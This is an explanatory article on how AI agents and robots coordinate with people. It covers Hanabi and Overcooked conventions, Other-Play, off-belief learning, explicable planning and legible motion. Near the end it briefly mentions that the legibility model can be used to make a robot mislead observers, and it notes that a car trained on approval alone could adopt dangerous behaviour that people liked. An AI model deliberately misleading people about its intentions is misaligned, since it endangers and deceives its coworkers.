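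They then recruited 60 people online and paired each of them with one of the three agents in all five kitchens. The agent trained with imitations of people scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two kitchens. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapted to their partner, which the imitations could not do.

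The agents' mistakes resemble those in the lever game. One kitchen is a ring, where two cooks can avoid collisions by both walking clockwise or both anticlockwise. The self-play and population agents usually used only one direction for any given part of the job. People had no such preference, and when they came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they gave up. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait there for the person to deliver the soup while she was filling the bottom pot.

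People easily got used to some of this behavior. In a cramped kitchen, the agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even if somebody was standing in the way. An observer could have predicted the route after a few deliveries, and people learned to keep that corner clear. The route was a nuisance because the agents had never needed another one when their partners were copies of themselves.

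### A card game played through hints

Overcooked mostly tests how players coordinate their movements. To study how players signal to each other, researchers use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except her own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, she names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in her partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit. The maximum score is 25, one point for each card on the stacks.

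The rules guarantee that a hint such as "these two are blue" is literally true, but the hint can also carry a convention. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a blue hint that means the partner should play her leftmost card, whatever its colour. Such conventions are efficient because one hint token can convey information that would otherwise take several. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) observe that optimal self-play policies commonly contain these arbitrary "handshakes".

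Hu and colleagues measured how well agents play together when their conventions differ. They trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method, varying the random starting point and the design of the network. The agents averaged a nearly perfect 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner had learned to respond to that hint by playing the second.

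### Other-Play: shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which keeps self-play but stops the copies from agreeing on labels. It relies on *symmetries*, ways of renaming the parts of a game that leave the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue everywhere doesn't change the rules or the score.

1. The designer lists the symmetries of the game.
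2. Before each practice game, the program draws a random renaming for each copy. One copy's red may be the other's green.
3. The copies play, and the program adjusts their shared policy to raise the score.

Self-play maximises J(π, π), the expected return when policy π is paired with a copy of itself. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all renamings φ. A rule that gives red one secret meaning and blue another fails under Other-Play, because the partner receives a random colour. In the lever game, renaming shuffles the nine equal levers, so favouring one of them earns 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever has no equal to swap with, so it still earns 0.9. Across 30 training runs, Other-Play agents settled on that lever and earned the same with strangers as with copies of themselves.

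In Hanabi, adding Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. A version that also learned to predict which of its cards were playable reached 22.07. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with this agent and one with an existing self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. In 20 comparisons between games that used the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 and worse in 3.

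The self-play agent in this experiment had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point. So agents from separate training runs can play well together and still be hard for people to play with. If the training method leads every run to the same odd convention, pairing agents from different runs will not reveal that it is odd.

Hu and colleagues also argued that if every designer used Other-Play, none could do better by switching to another method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes their proof as informal. In practice, the designer has to supply the symmetries, which Cui and colleagues note are computationally hard to find. Shuffling also doesn't remove conventions that treat all labels alike. For example, one agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The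 numbers on the cards have no symmetry, because a 1 must come before a 2, so agents can still give number hints secret meanings.

### Off-belief learning: hints that mean what they say

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) took a stricter approach that needs no list of symmetries. It illustrates the approach with a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob does not. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without affecting the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the pet, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline and earn 0.5.

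Self-play agents use the light to signal which animal is present. In about half the training runs, "on" comes to mean cat, and in the others it means dog. Agents paired with copies of themselves earn 10 points every time, while agents from different runs earn 10 or −10 depending on whether their codes agree. A person in Bob's place would not know which animal the light meant.

In off-belief learning, the agent interprets everything that has already happened as if some fixed policy, π₀, had chosen the actions. When it plans ahead, however, it assumes that both players will follow the new policy, π₁, that it is learning. The value of an action *a* after a history *h* is therefore

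Q(h, a) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) · [R(s, a) + V(s′)]

The sum runs over every situation *s* the agent might be in. P is how likely that situation would be if π₀ had made all the past moves, R is the immediate reward, and V is the expected return from the next situation *s′* if everyone then follows π₁.

At the first level, π₀ picks actions at random. A random Alice would switch on the light equally often for a cat and a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice can work out that using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to the team. Ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5 because Bob will see the pet for himself, so she removes the barrier. The pair earns half of what two copies could earn with a private code, but strangers trained in the same way also get 5 every time.

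If an agent assumed that Bob's *future* actions were random too, it would never give up points to remove the barrier, because Bob would not use what he saw. It would end the game for 1 point instead. Off-belief learning therefore assumes random actions only in the past.

Hanabi has too many possible hands to calculate the values exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict an agent's own cards as if all past moves had been random. During training, the program repeatedly sampled a possible hand from these predictions, simulated the agent's move and the partner's reply, and used the resulting score to adjust the policy. The finished first-level policy then served as π₀ for a second level. A second-level agent interprets a hint as coming from a partner who shares useful facts, so it can draw modest conclusions from what the partner chose to mention or avoid. Each further level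 uses the previous one as its π₀.

These are the average scores for two players. The last column comes from games with a program that imitates people who play Hanabi online.

| Training | With a copy | With another run | With imitated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

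The self-play agents had different networks, so their row is only roughly comparable. Agents that rely on literal information alone, without conventions, score about three points less than Other-Play agents when paired with their copies, but they lose almost nothing when they switch partners. Other-Play agents had mostly learned to signal through number hints, and when Hu and colleagues paired them with a program that signalled through colours, they averaged only 4.05.

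In theory, every training run of off-belief learning arrives at the same policy if players take turns. But small errors add up at the higher levels, and Hu and colleagues saw runs arrive at different policies in the game with the pet. Even the best agent scored about seven points lower with agents that imitate people than with a copy of itself.

### The convention gap

Scores show that partners misunderstand each other, but not how much each reads into the other's actions. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures this directly in Hanabi. For each card played, the paper calculates the chance that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

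In their worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. After removing the cards the player can see elsewhere, eight possibilities remain: one copy each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight would fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be +52.5 percentage points, and they must be getting information from something other than the literal hints.

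Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to three sets of games.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Two AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The AI pairs were programs that follow hand-written rules, not agents trained by reinforcement learning. Most of them play cautiously, and about 82% of the cards in these games were certain to fit. The result does not show that AI agents lack conventions. When Fukushima and colleagues tested off-belief agents, the gap rose with each level, from +1.6 at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5. They did not measure ordinary self-play agents, whose private codes would presumably produce a large gap when they are paired with a copy.

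The games between people and AI partners show a different source of confusion. The partners were three hand-written programs from an earlier study. Two of them, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without aiming at a particular action. Judged by literal information alone, the cards people played should have failed about 40% of the time with all three partners. They actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Most people who played with both Outer and one of the other programs showed the same difference, so it does not come from weaker players happening to be paired with Outer.

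A natural reading is that people assumed every hint had a purpose, and Outer's hints had none of the kind they assumed. The largest discrepancy appeared with cards that no hint had pointed to. When two people played together, plays of these cards failed 22.3% of the time, although the literal prediction was 68.5%. With an AI partner, they failed 84.3% of the time, worse than the predicted 72.2%. Fukushima and colleagues caution that the gap alone cannot establish that anyone misread a signal. The gap can also be positive without any agreed convention if a partner tends to hint at playable cards. Two of the 228 participants supplied more than half of the human plays, but weighting every participant equally lowered the overall gap only from +16.4 to +14.6.

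If that reading is right, removing conventions from an agent does not necessarily make it easy to work with. A worker used to colleagues will look for meaning in a robot's pause or turn, but a robot trained to act only on literal information does not use those movements to signal anything.

### The hint about a different card

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared people's conventions with those of the off-belief agents in detail. The level 5 agent averaged 24.16 points with its copy, against 18.52 for pairs of people. (The human average counts a game as zero if the team loses all three lives. Counting the cards played before the loss raises it to 20.3.)

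In common situations the agent and the people behaved alike. The agent made 40% of its plays immediately after a colour hint had pointed to the card. The hint reveals nothing about the number, so these plays should have failed 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% did. In effect, level 5 had learned the rule "a colour hint means play this card". People made 29% of their plays in this situation, with almost the same gap between expected and actual failure rates.

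People and the agent differed over hints that point to one card but mean the partner should play another. In one version, which experienced players call a *finesse*, a hint about card A means that the partner should play card B from an agreed position in her hand. Plays that followed a colour hint to a different card made up 2.64% of people's plays and 0.28% of the agent's. In 193 of these cases, people played a card that no hint had pointed to. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but 5.7% failed.

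Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint. Each level interprets past actions as if the level below had chosen them, so if the level below never used a hint about A to mean B, the next level has no basis for reading it that way. People do not work out the finesse for themselves either. The players in these games belong to an online community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers, so the figures are for trained partners, not strangers.

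Removing a confusing convention after training may just move the surprise elsewhere, because meanings that look like separate rules can stand in for one another. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the same plays reappeared a turn later, so the hint still meant the same thing to the agents and only the timing had changed. Forbidding the agents ever to play a card on a colour hint alone lowered the score by 5.77 points.

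### More partners and more kitchens

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, and research groups have often built imitations of people that other groups could not use. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a common test for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected more than 147,000 games from the same online community and trained programs to imitate the players. Pure imitations do badly in positions they have not seen, so they then improved the programs by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from human play. Researchers can download 3,079 of the human games to train their own agents, but the imitation programs stay on a server and each entrant must register an evaluation of 1,000 games in advance, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

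Dizdarević and colleagues tested several kinds of agent as baselines, including agents trained with off-belief learning, agents trained alongside imitations of people, and one built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that current methods still have great difficulty producing partners that suit people. But the games used as the standard all follow the community's published conventions, so an agent could do well by learning those and still confuse people playing Hanabi for the first time.

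Another line of work trains a single agent in many kitchens. Carroll and colleagues wondered in 2019 whether this would make self-play work better. A habit such as "always use the top pot" is useless if the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else, so the agent might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 with randomly generated kitchens, and that their agents learned to cooperate better with unfamiliar people, though they had trained only with copies of themselves.

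Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play in many kitchens still form conventions. They trained several such agents separately and compared their actions in identical situations. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some carried an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two places, agents trained this way coped with new locations but did noticeably worse with new partners.

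Their own method uses these disagreements. They froze six of the agents, along with versions saved early, midway and late in training. A new agent then practised with all these partners in many kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game at every step, which requires some idea of what its partner is about to do.

Seventy-three people each played a short game with the new agent and with five others, in random order, in one of two kitchens. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the others, even though it had never trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Its score still did not reward courtesy, so the 2019 complaints about headstrong agents seem to be at least partly due to how those agents were trained.

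The questionnaire covered whether the agent adapted, acted consistently and seemed human-like, but not whether people could tell what it would do next. Adapting might make the agent harder to predict. In one situation, the new agent dropped its onion into the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, relying on the partner to help fill it. With a less trained partner, it walked to a different pot that needed only one more onion. The choice is sensible, but like the lamp robot's handovers, it depends on an estimate the partner cannot see, in this case an estimate of her skill. A person who fumbles once might see the agent head to a different pot and not know why.

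### Learning about each other during the task

People who play together regularly notice what a partner's hint meant last time, and they invent new signals as they go. Hu and colleagues say off-belief learning does not capture this. They add that people choose which cards to discard partly so that others can predict their choices. An agent rewarded only for the score will do this only if its training partners use that predictability.

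In the 2019 experiment, the agent practised with imitations of people that did not learn during a game, so it could not learn to take advantage of a person who does. Zhang and colleagues also froze their partners' policies. An agent trained with such partners can learn to adjust to them, but it has no chance to discover that a partner could learn from it. For example, it would not find out that using a signal consistently for the first ten minutes makes the rest of the shift easier.

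A designer could tell the worker at the lamp bench what the dip of the gripper means, as the Hanabi community explains its finesse. This is practical for one signal, but a policy trained by self-play may contain hundreds that nobody has written down, and they may change whenever the designer retrains it.

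## Why can an optimal plan look like a mistake to a colleague?

Even a robot that uses no private signals can baffle the person beside it if its model of the task differs from hers. Suppose the lamp robot has to fetch parts from a storeroom, either by a short route through a corridor or by a detour round the outside of the workshop. This morning fallen boxes block the corridor, and the short route would take 20 units of time and effort, including clearing them. The detour takes 12, so the robot chooses it. The worker doesn't know about the boxes. She thinks the short route takes 8 units and the detour 12, so the robot seems to her to waste 4.

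Both would choose the better route, but they disagree about which one that is because one of them is missing a fact. People can also be wrong about a robot's abilities. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated movements. These may be optimal given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes that the car drives as she does will find them reckless. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found a similar mismatch with commercial AI agents. Participants generally completed their tasks, which the researchers had kept simple, but they often did not know what to expect from a prompt or why an agent needed them to take over.

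Different time horizons can also make an optimal plan look like a mistake. A worker who thinks only about the next few seconds might judge the lamp robot's trips to the rack with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of the robot's 0.9. At 0.25, the trips look half as valuable as fitting the bench shade.

### What makes a plan inexplicable

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define the problem with two models. One is the model the robot plans with, which covers the facts, the goal, and what each action does and costs. The other is the person's understanding of that model. Write π*_R for the best plan in the robot's model, π*_H for the best plan in the person's, and C_H for what a plan costs according to her. The robot's plan is *inexplicable* if

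C_H(π*_R) > C_H(π*_H)

In the corridor example, the condition is 12 > 8, and the robot appears to waste the difference of 4. The condition doesn't include the short route's true cost of 20, so a plan can be far better than the alternatives and still be inexplicable. If the worker also believed that a door on the detour was locked, she would think the robot's plan was impossible.

An *explicable* plan is one whose cost in the person's model is equal or close to that of the plan she would choose.

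### The price of acting as expected

A designer can make the robot minimise its true cost plus a weight, w, times the apparent waste. The total is then 12 + 4w for the detour and 20 for the short route, because the worker sees no waste in the short route. At w = 1 the robot still takes the detour, since 16 is less than 20. Once w exceeds 2, it enters the blocked corridor, which raises its true cost by 8, to avoid an apparent waste of 4.

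Planning researchers call this approach *explicable planning*. Kulkarni and colleagues used a version that adds the plan's cost to its distance from what a person expects. To learn what people expect, they showed simulated drives to 20 licensed drivers, who marked each of the car's actions as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that the drivers found explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the expected plans from the majority answers. They dropped two questions, including one about whether the car should signal as soon as it drifts from the centre of its lane, because opinion was almost evenly split. So even for ordinary driving, people did not all expect the same behaviour.

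A program then learned to predict the scores from how much a plan differed from the expected one in its actions, how those actions made later ones possible, and the situations it passed through. In tests on 13 new problems, ten people scored the explicable plans higher than the lowest-cost plans every time. Seven of the explicable plans had a higher cost, but the other six had the same cost. A plan can be made explicable without raising its cost when the order of actions doesn't affect the cost. For example, a car performs the same actions whether it signals before or after changing lanes, so a planner that minimizes only cost may put them in either order.

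### Learning what a person expects

These methods need a written model of the task and of the person's expectations. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where outcomes may be uncertain and the agent has to learn what people expect. In their example, a drone flies in a strong wind that the observer does not know about, so she expects a nearly straight flight. The most efficient path is a wide curve, but a zigzag that stays closer to the straight line would probably seem more natural to her.

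Their agent maximises

expected return − λ · D(p_A ‖ p_H)

Here p_A is the probability of each course of events under the agent's policy, p_H is the probability the person would assign to it, and λ is a weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p_A departs from p_H and is zero when the two are equal.

Suppose the worker expects the robot to take the corridor with probability 0.9 and the detour with probability 0.1. Always taking the detour then has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. With λ = 2, it scores −12 − 2 × 2.30 = −16.6, while always taking the corridor scores −20.2. But the best policy takes the detour 86% of the time and the blocked corridor 14% of the time, for a score of −16.3. Because the worker is uncertain what the robot will do, the robot scores higher by reproducing some of that uncertainty. Its behaviour is closer to her expectations overall than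 if it always took the detour, but harder to forecast on any given trip.

To infer the expectations, Gong and Zhang show people pairs of short clips of the agent and ask which one they expected more. A program learns a score, u, for each action in each state, and adds up the scores over a clip to get a total, U. It assumes that a person picks the first clip with probability

e^(U₁) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂))

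If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, she should pick the first clip 73% of the time. The program adjusts u until it fits people's answers. At every step, the agent then receives λ·u in addition to its ordinary reward, along with terms for randomness that follow from the divergence.

Gong and Zhang show that, in theory, u combines the probability that the person expects an action with the probability that she expects its result. The agent then doesn't have to learn the two separately, which would be impractical. But it can't tell from a low score for the detour whether the worker thinks the corridor is clear or would object to the detour anyway. Telling her about the boxes would help only if she thinks the corridor is clear.

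Gong and Zhang first tested the method with simulated people. In one task, the person believed that the robot would slip on ice but cross sand easily. In fact the robot got stuck on sand, so the agent took the icy route, against her expectation. In another task, the robot could cross sand with some loss of reward, and the agent did as she expected. Its average return there was 92.4, compared with 93.3 for an agent that ignored expectations. A rival method, which multiplied the probabilities from an expected policy and a reward-seeking one, got stuck in the first task because the two policies conflicted. The new agent's apparent good judgement depended on λ, which the researchers had tuned by hand.

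### When the expectation is wrong

A person may expect something dangerous. Gong and Zhang's experiment with people used a simulated car on a sleety road, behind another car that suddenly slows down. Of the 14 people whose answers trained the system, 12 expected braking to work well, even though they had been told about the sleet and the road was too slippery for it. The researchers then compared three agents:

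| Agent | Behaviour | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the designer's reward only | Changes lane at once | 5.0 |
| Follows people's expectations only | Brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 |
| Explicable Policy Search | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 |

Changing lanes at once was the most efficient response on that road, but the 11 raters scored the car that did so no higher than the car that only braked, which came dangerously close to the one in front. With so few raters, the gap between 5.0 and 5.9 may be chance. But nothing in the ratings suggests that people noticed the danger, and a designer who trained the car on approval alone could end up with the dangerous one. The best-rated agent did what people expected as long as that was safe.

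So conforming to a mistaken expectation can be worse than surprising someone, and the robot in the corridor will also choose the worse option if the designer puts enough weight on explicability. One remedy is to set limits that no weight can override. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for seeking explicable behaviour while limiting safety risk both during and after learning. In the corridor, a designer could forbid any route with a true cost above 15. The robot would then take the detour however much weight the designer put on the worker's impression.

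Sometimes the person's model is better than the robot's. Kulkarni and colleagues also studied a robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices on a tray. The robot's optimal plan was to carry both together, although the cup might tip over and spill onto the device. The explicable plan made separate trips, which always had a higher cost in the robot's model, and nine people gave it higher scores. The surprising plan was optimal only because the robot's cost model left out something the observers cared about. The formula for an inexplicable plan doesn't distinguish this case from the blocked corridor, since it shows only that the two models differ. A colleague's surprise may therefore be the first sign that the designer left out a cost.

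### The price of explaining

If the robot's model of the world is right, it can keep its plan and correct the person's model. This is called *model reconciliation*. The robot looks for the smallest set of facts that would make its plan the best one in the person's updated model. In the corridor example, "boxes block the corridor" is enough. The worker then agrees that the short route costs 20 and no longer sees the robot's route as wasteful. If sending the message adds 1 unit, the total cost is 13.

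| Weight on apparent waste | Detour, no message | Short route | Detour with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 12.4 | 20 | 13 |
| w = 1 | 16 | 20 | 13 |
| w = 3 | 24 | 20 | 13 |

The robot says nothing while w is below 0.25, because the penalty for confusing the worker is then smaller than the penalty for sending a message. Above 0.25 it explains, and it never needs to enter the blocked corridor. Conforming becomes worthwhile only if w is above 2 and the penalty for a message is more than 8 units, perhaps because the worker is concentrating on something delicate.

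Listing every difference between the two models would justify the robot's plan but might overwhelm the worker with detail. Describing only the steps of the plan would leave out the boxes, because they are not on the detour. Even the smallest explanation that justifies the plan can stop being enough when the worker learns more. Suppose she believes that a side door is locked, while the robot's map shows that the door is open but has crates stacked behind it. Telling her about the boxes justifies today's detour. If the robot mentions tomorrow that the door is open, she may conclude that it should have gone that way, until she hears about the crates.

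Chakraborti and colleagues tested such explanations with people in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while a commander outside has the old one. In the first experiment, 22 people took the robot's role and marked up the commander's map to justify 12 routes. Twelve had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest sufficient one. Participants agreed more readily that map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

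In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged, on 12 maps, whether the robot's route was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly answered correctly. For the complete explanations, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they always accompanied the best route, so people who blindly trusted the robot would also have been right. The partial explanations provide better evidence, because on several maps they showed only that the route would work, and people generally did not mistake it for the best one.

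Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study, but the study had no comparison group that received no explanations. The robot also had an exact copy of the person's map, whereas a real robot would have to guess what was on that map.

People asked for explanations considerably less often when the robot's route was already the best on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. The formula for explicability assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model, but they often can't, and telling them more facts about the building would not help them find it.

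The study also measured what each approach cost the robot:

| Plan | Average cost of the plan | Average number of facts to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the person's map | 16 | 0 |

Acting entirely as expected nearly tripled the cost. By these averages, the robot should follow its own best plan and explain it if communicating each fact adds less than 2 units to the total cost. The compromise is best between 2 and 7.5 units, and acting entirely as expected is best only above 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of trials.

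### Plans that explain themselves

A robot can also inform people through what it does. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats messages as actions with a cost, so one planner can choose between moving, explaining and conforming. In its rescue example, an ordinary move costs 10. When each message costs 1, the robot takes its own best route and sends two messages, one saying that a passage is clear and the other that a different passage is blocked. When each message costs 100, the robot goes through a door that the commander believes is locked. Opening the door shows her that it was not locked, so the robot has to send only one message.

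The researchers first required their planner to choose a plan that would look optimal to the commander. When they changed this requirement into a penalty, the robot took the same route through the door but sent no message. It accepted some apparent waste because removing it would have taken too much effort, as the lamp robot does when w is small. The researchers tested the planner's speed on standard planning problems but didn't test it with people, and they cited earlier experiments on how people respond to such plans.

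Explaining is harder for an agent that learned by reinforcement. A planner can pass on an explicit fact about the boxes, but a learned policy may have only a higher action value for one turning than for another, as at the lamp bench. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that explanation needs a vocabulary shared with the person, and that the internal representations of modern learning systems may not translate into it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) addresses this gap with explanations that should let people without AI training identify which features of an agent's surroundings caused an unexpected action. Even a perfect explanation of that kind would not show whether the person had overlooked those features or understood them differently, which the robot needs to know to choose a short explanation.

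### Does the surprise wear off?

The robot could keep taking the detour and let people get used to it. This requires nothing extra of the robot, but it takes time and works only partly. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested the idea with 25 people online. Participants imagined how a two-armed robot would reach for a bottle on a table, then watched three videos and picked the movement they had expected. Next they studied recordings of the robot reaching for the bottle in 13 positions and took the test again. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

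This training was close to ideal, because the robot had a single task, the examples went from simple to complex, and the instructions told people to learn how it moved. People still picked the wrong movement, or none, nearly a quarter of the time. The alternatives in the test differed from the real movement by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or elbow, which is enough to matter to someone standing next to the arm. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that what people learned could fail to carry over to new situations.

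In a second experiment, the researchers changed the robot's cost function so that it moved its shoulder more to save effort in the wrist, the opposite of what people do when they reach. This less natural movement was optimal for the new cost function, but some of it never became highly predictable, even after people had seen more than twice as many examples. So the claim that surprise fades holds best for robots whose behaviour is already fairly natural.

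At the corridor, the worker would have to learn why the robot takes the detour as well as learning to expect it. After a few trips she may expect the detour but think the robot always goes the long way round. When somebody clears the boxes, the robot will return to the short route and surprise her again, although its policy has not changed. Even if she works out the reason after two trips, she will already have seen 8 units of apparent waste. At w = 1, that is eight times the penalty for telling her at the start.

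Familiarity can also make people too confident. In a third experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people felt more comfortable working or standing beside the robot once they knew how it moved, but many then stood closer to it than was safe.

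## Why can the most efficient movement hide what a robot intends?

The worker outside the blocked corridor misread the robot because she lacked a fact. At the lamp bench, she may have all the information the robot has about the task and choose the same path to each shade as it would. She still may not be able to tell which of two neighbouring shades it is reaching for, because efficient reaches towards them start out alike.

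In 2013 Dragan and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically. They assumed that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently. Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action and have found that people apply it to robots too. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the full account, including a method for planning legible movements and experiments on how people interpret them.

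### Inferring a goal from part of a path

An observer sees the robot leave its starting point S and arrive at Q. For each object G that it might want, she compares the cost of going to G by way of Q with the cost of going there directly. The probability she gives to G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · e^(−C − V_G(Q)) / e^(−V_G(S)) · P(G)

- C is the cost of the path so far.
- V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G.
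- V_G(S) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to G.
- P(G) is the probability she gave to G before the robot moved.
- Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The sum C + V_G(Q) − V_G(S) is the effort the robot will have wasted if G is its goal, and the probability of G falls exponentially as this waste grows. The formula is an approximation because it includes only the path from Q to G that takes the least effort. An exact calculation would include every path the robot might still take to G, which would be much harder.

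Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one shade to the left at (−3, 4) and another to the right at (3, 4). Each is 5 units away, and the shortest path is the most efficient. The robot's goal is the right-hand shade, but the observer starts with no reason to expect one over the other.

| First unit of movement | Waste if going right | Waste if going left | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
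| Straight at the right-hand shade, to (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Sideways, to (1, 0) | 0.47 | 1.66 | 77% |

For the straight movement, the two goals get weights of e⁰ = 1 and e^(−0.82) = 0.44, so the robot's goal has a probability of 1/1.44, or 69%. For the sideways movement, the weights are 0.62 and 0.19, which raises the probability to 77%. The straight path is the most efficient, but most of it goes forwards, which brings the hand closer to both shades. Only the sideways part of the movement helps distinguish between them. Starting sideways makes the robot's goal clearer, but the path is 5.47 units long, about 9% longer than the shortest.

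Dragan and Srinivasa rate a whole movement by averaging the probability an observer assigns to the robot's true goal at each moment, with more weight on earlier moments. In a ten-second reach, the probability after one second might count nine times as much as the probability after nine seconds.

### One movement, two observers

Someone who already knows that the robot wants the right-hand shade expects a straight reach. In the same model, she considers the sideways path only 62% as likely as the straight one (e^(−0.47)), and she may wonder what the robot is avoiding. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with how people write carefully for others but scrawl in their diaries. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl.

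The longer path can still save the team time. Suppose the hand covers one unit per second and the worker fetches the matching lamp base as soon as she is 75% sure which shade is coming. She is that sure after 1.30 seconds if the robot goes straight and after 0.93 seconds if it starts sideways. Starting sideways lets her begin 0.37 seconds sooner, but the shade arrives 0.47 seconds later. The pair finishes sooner if fetching the base takes her longer than the reach takes the robot, but later if she would have been waiting for the shade anyway.

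How much a robot has to exaggerate its movement depends on the scene. The closer together the objects are, the further its path must bend to show which one it is reaching for. If there are three objects in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is already the most legible, because bending either way would suggest a neighbouring object. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulated scenes, the legible path passed closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because bending towards that side made it clearer which of two goals the robot was heading for. The added clarity would not be worth the risk if the obstacle were a person's arm.

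A robot can also use the formula to mislead. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the approach to deception, gestures, and helping people steer a robot by remote control.

### What people made of the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the predicted conflict with 432 people, who watched slowed-down videos online. In each video, a simple dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reached for one of two objects that stood close together. Each character had one path that scored better for predictability and one that scored better for legibility. The differences were sometimes modest. HERB's curved path scored 0.67 for legibility and 0.42 for predictability, while its straighter path scored 0.63 and 0.54.

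To measure legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct guesses scored more the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored zero. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have scored about 2.5. The advantage was statistically significant but small. It was weaker for the human than for the dot and HERB, perhaps because people have such firm expectations of human movement that a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

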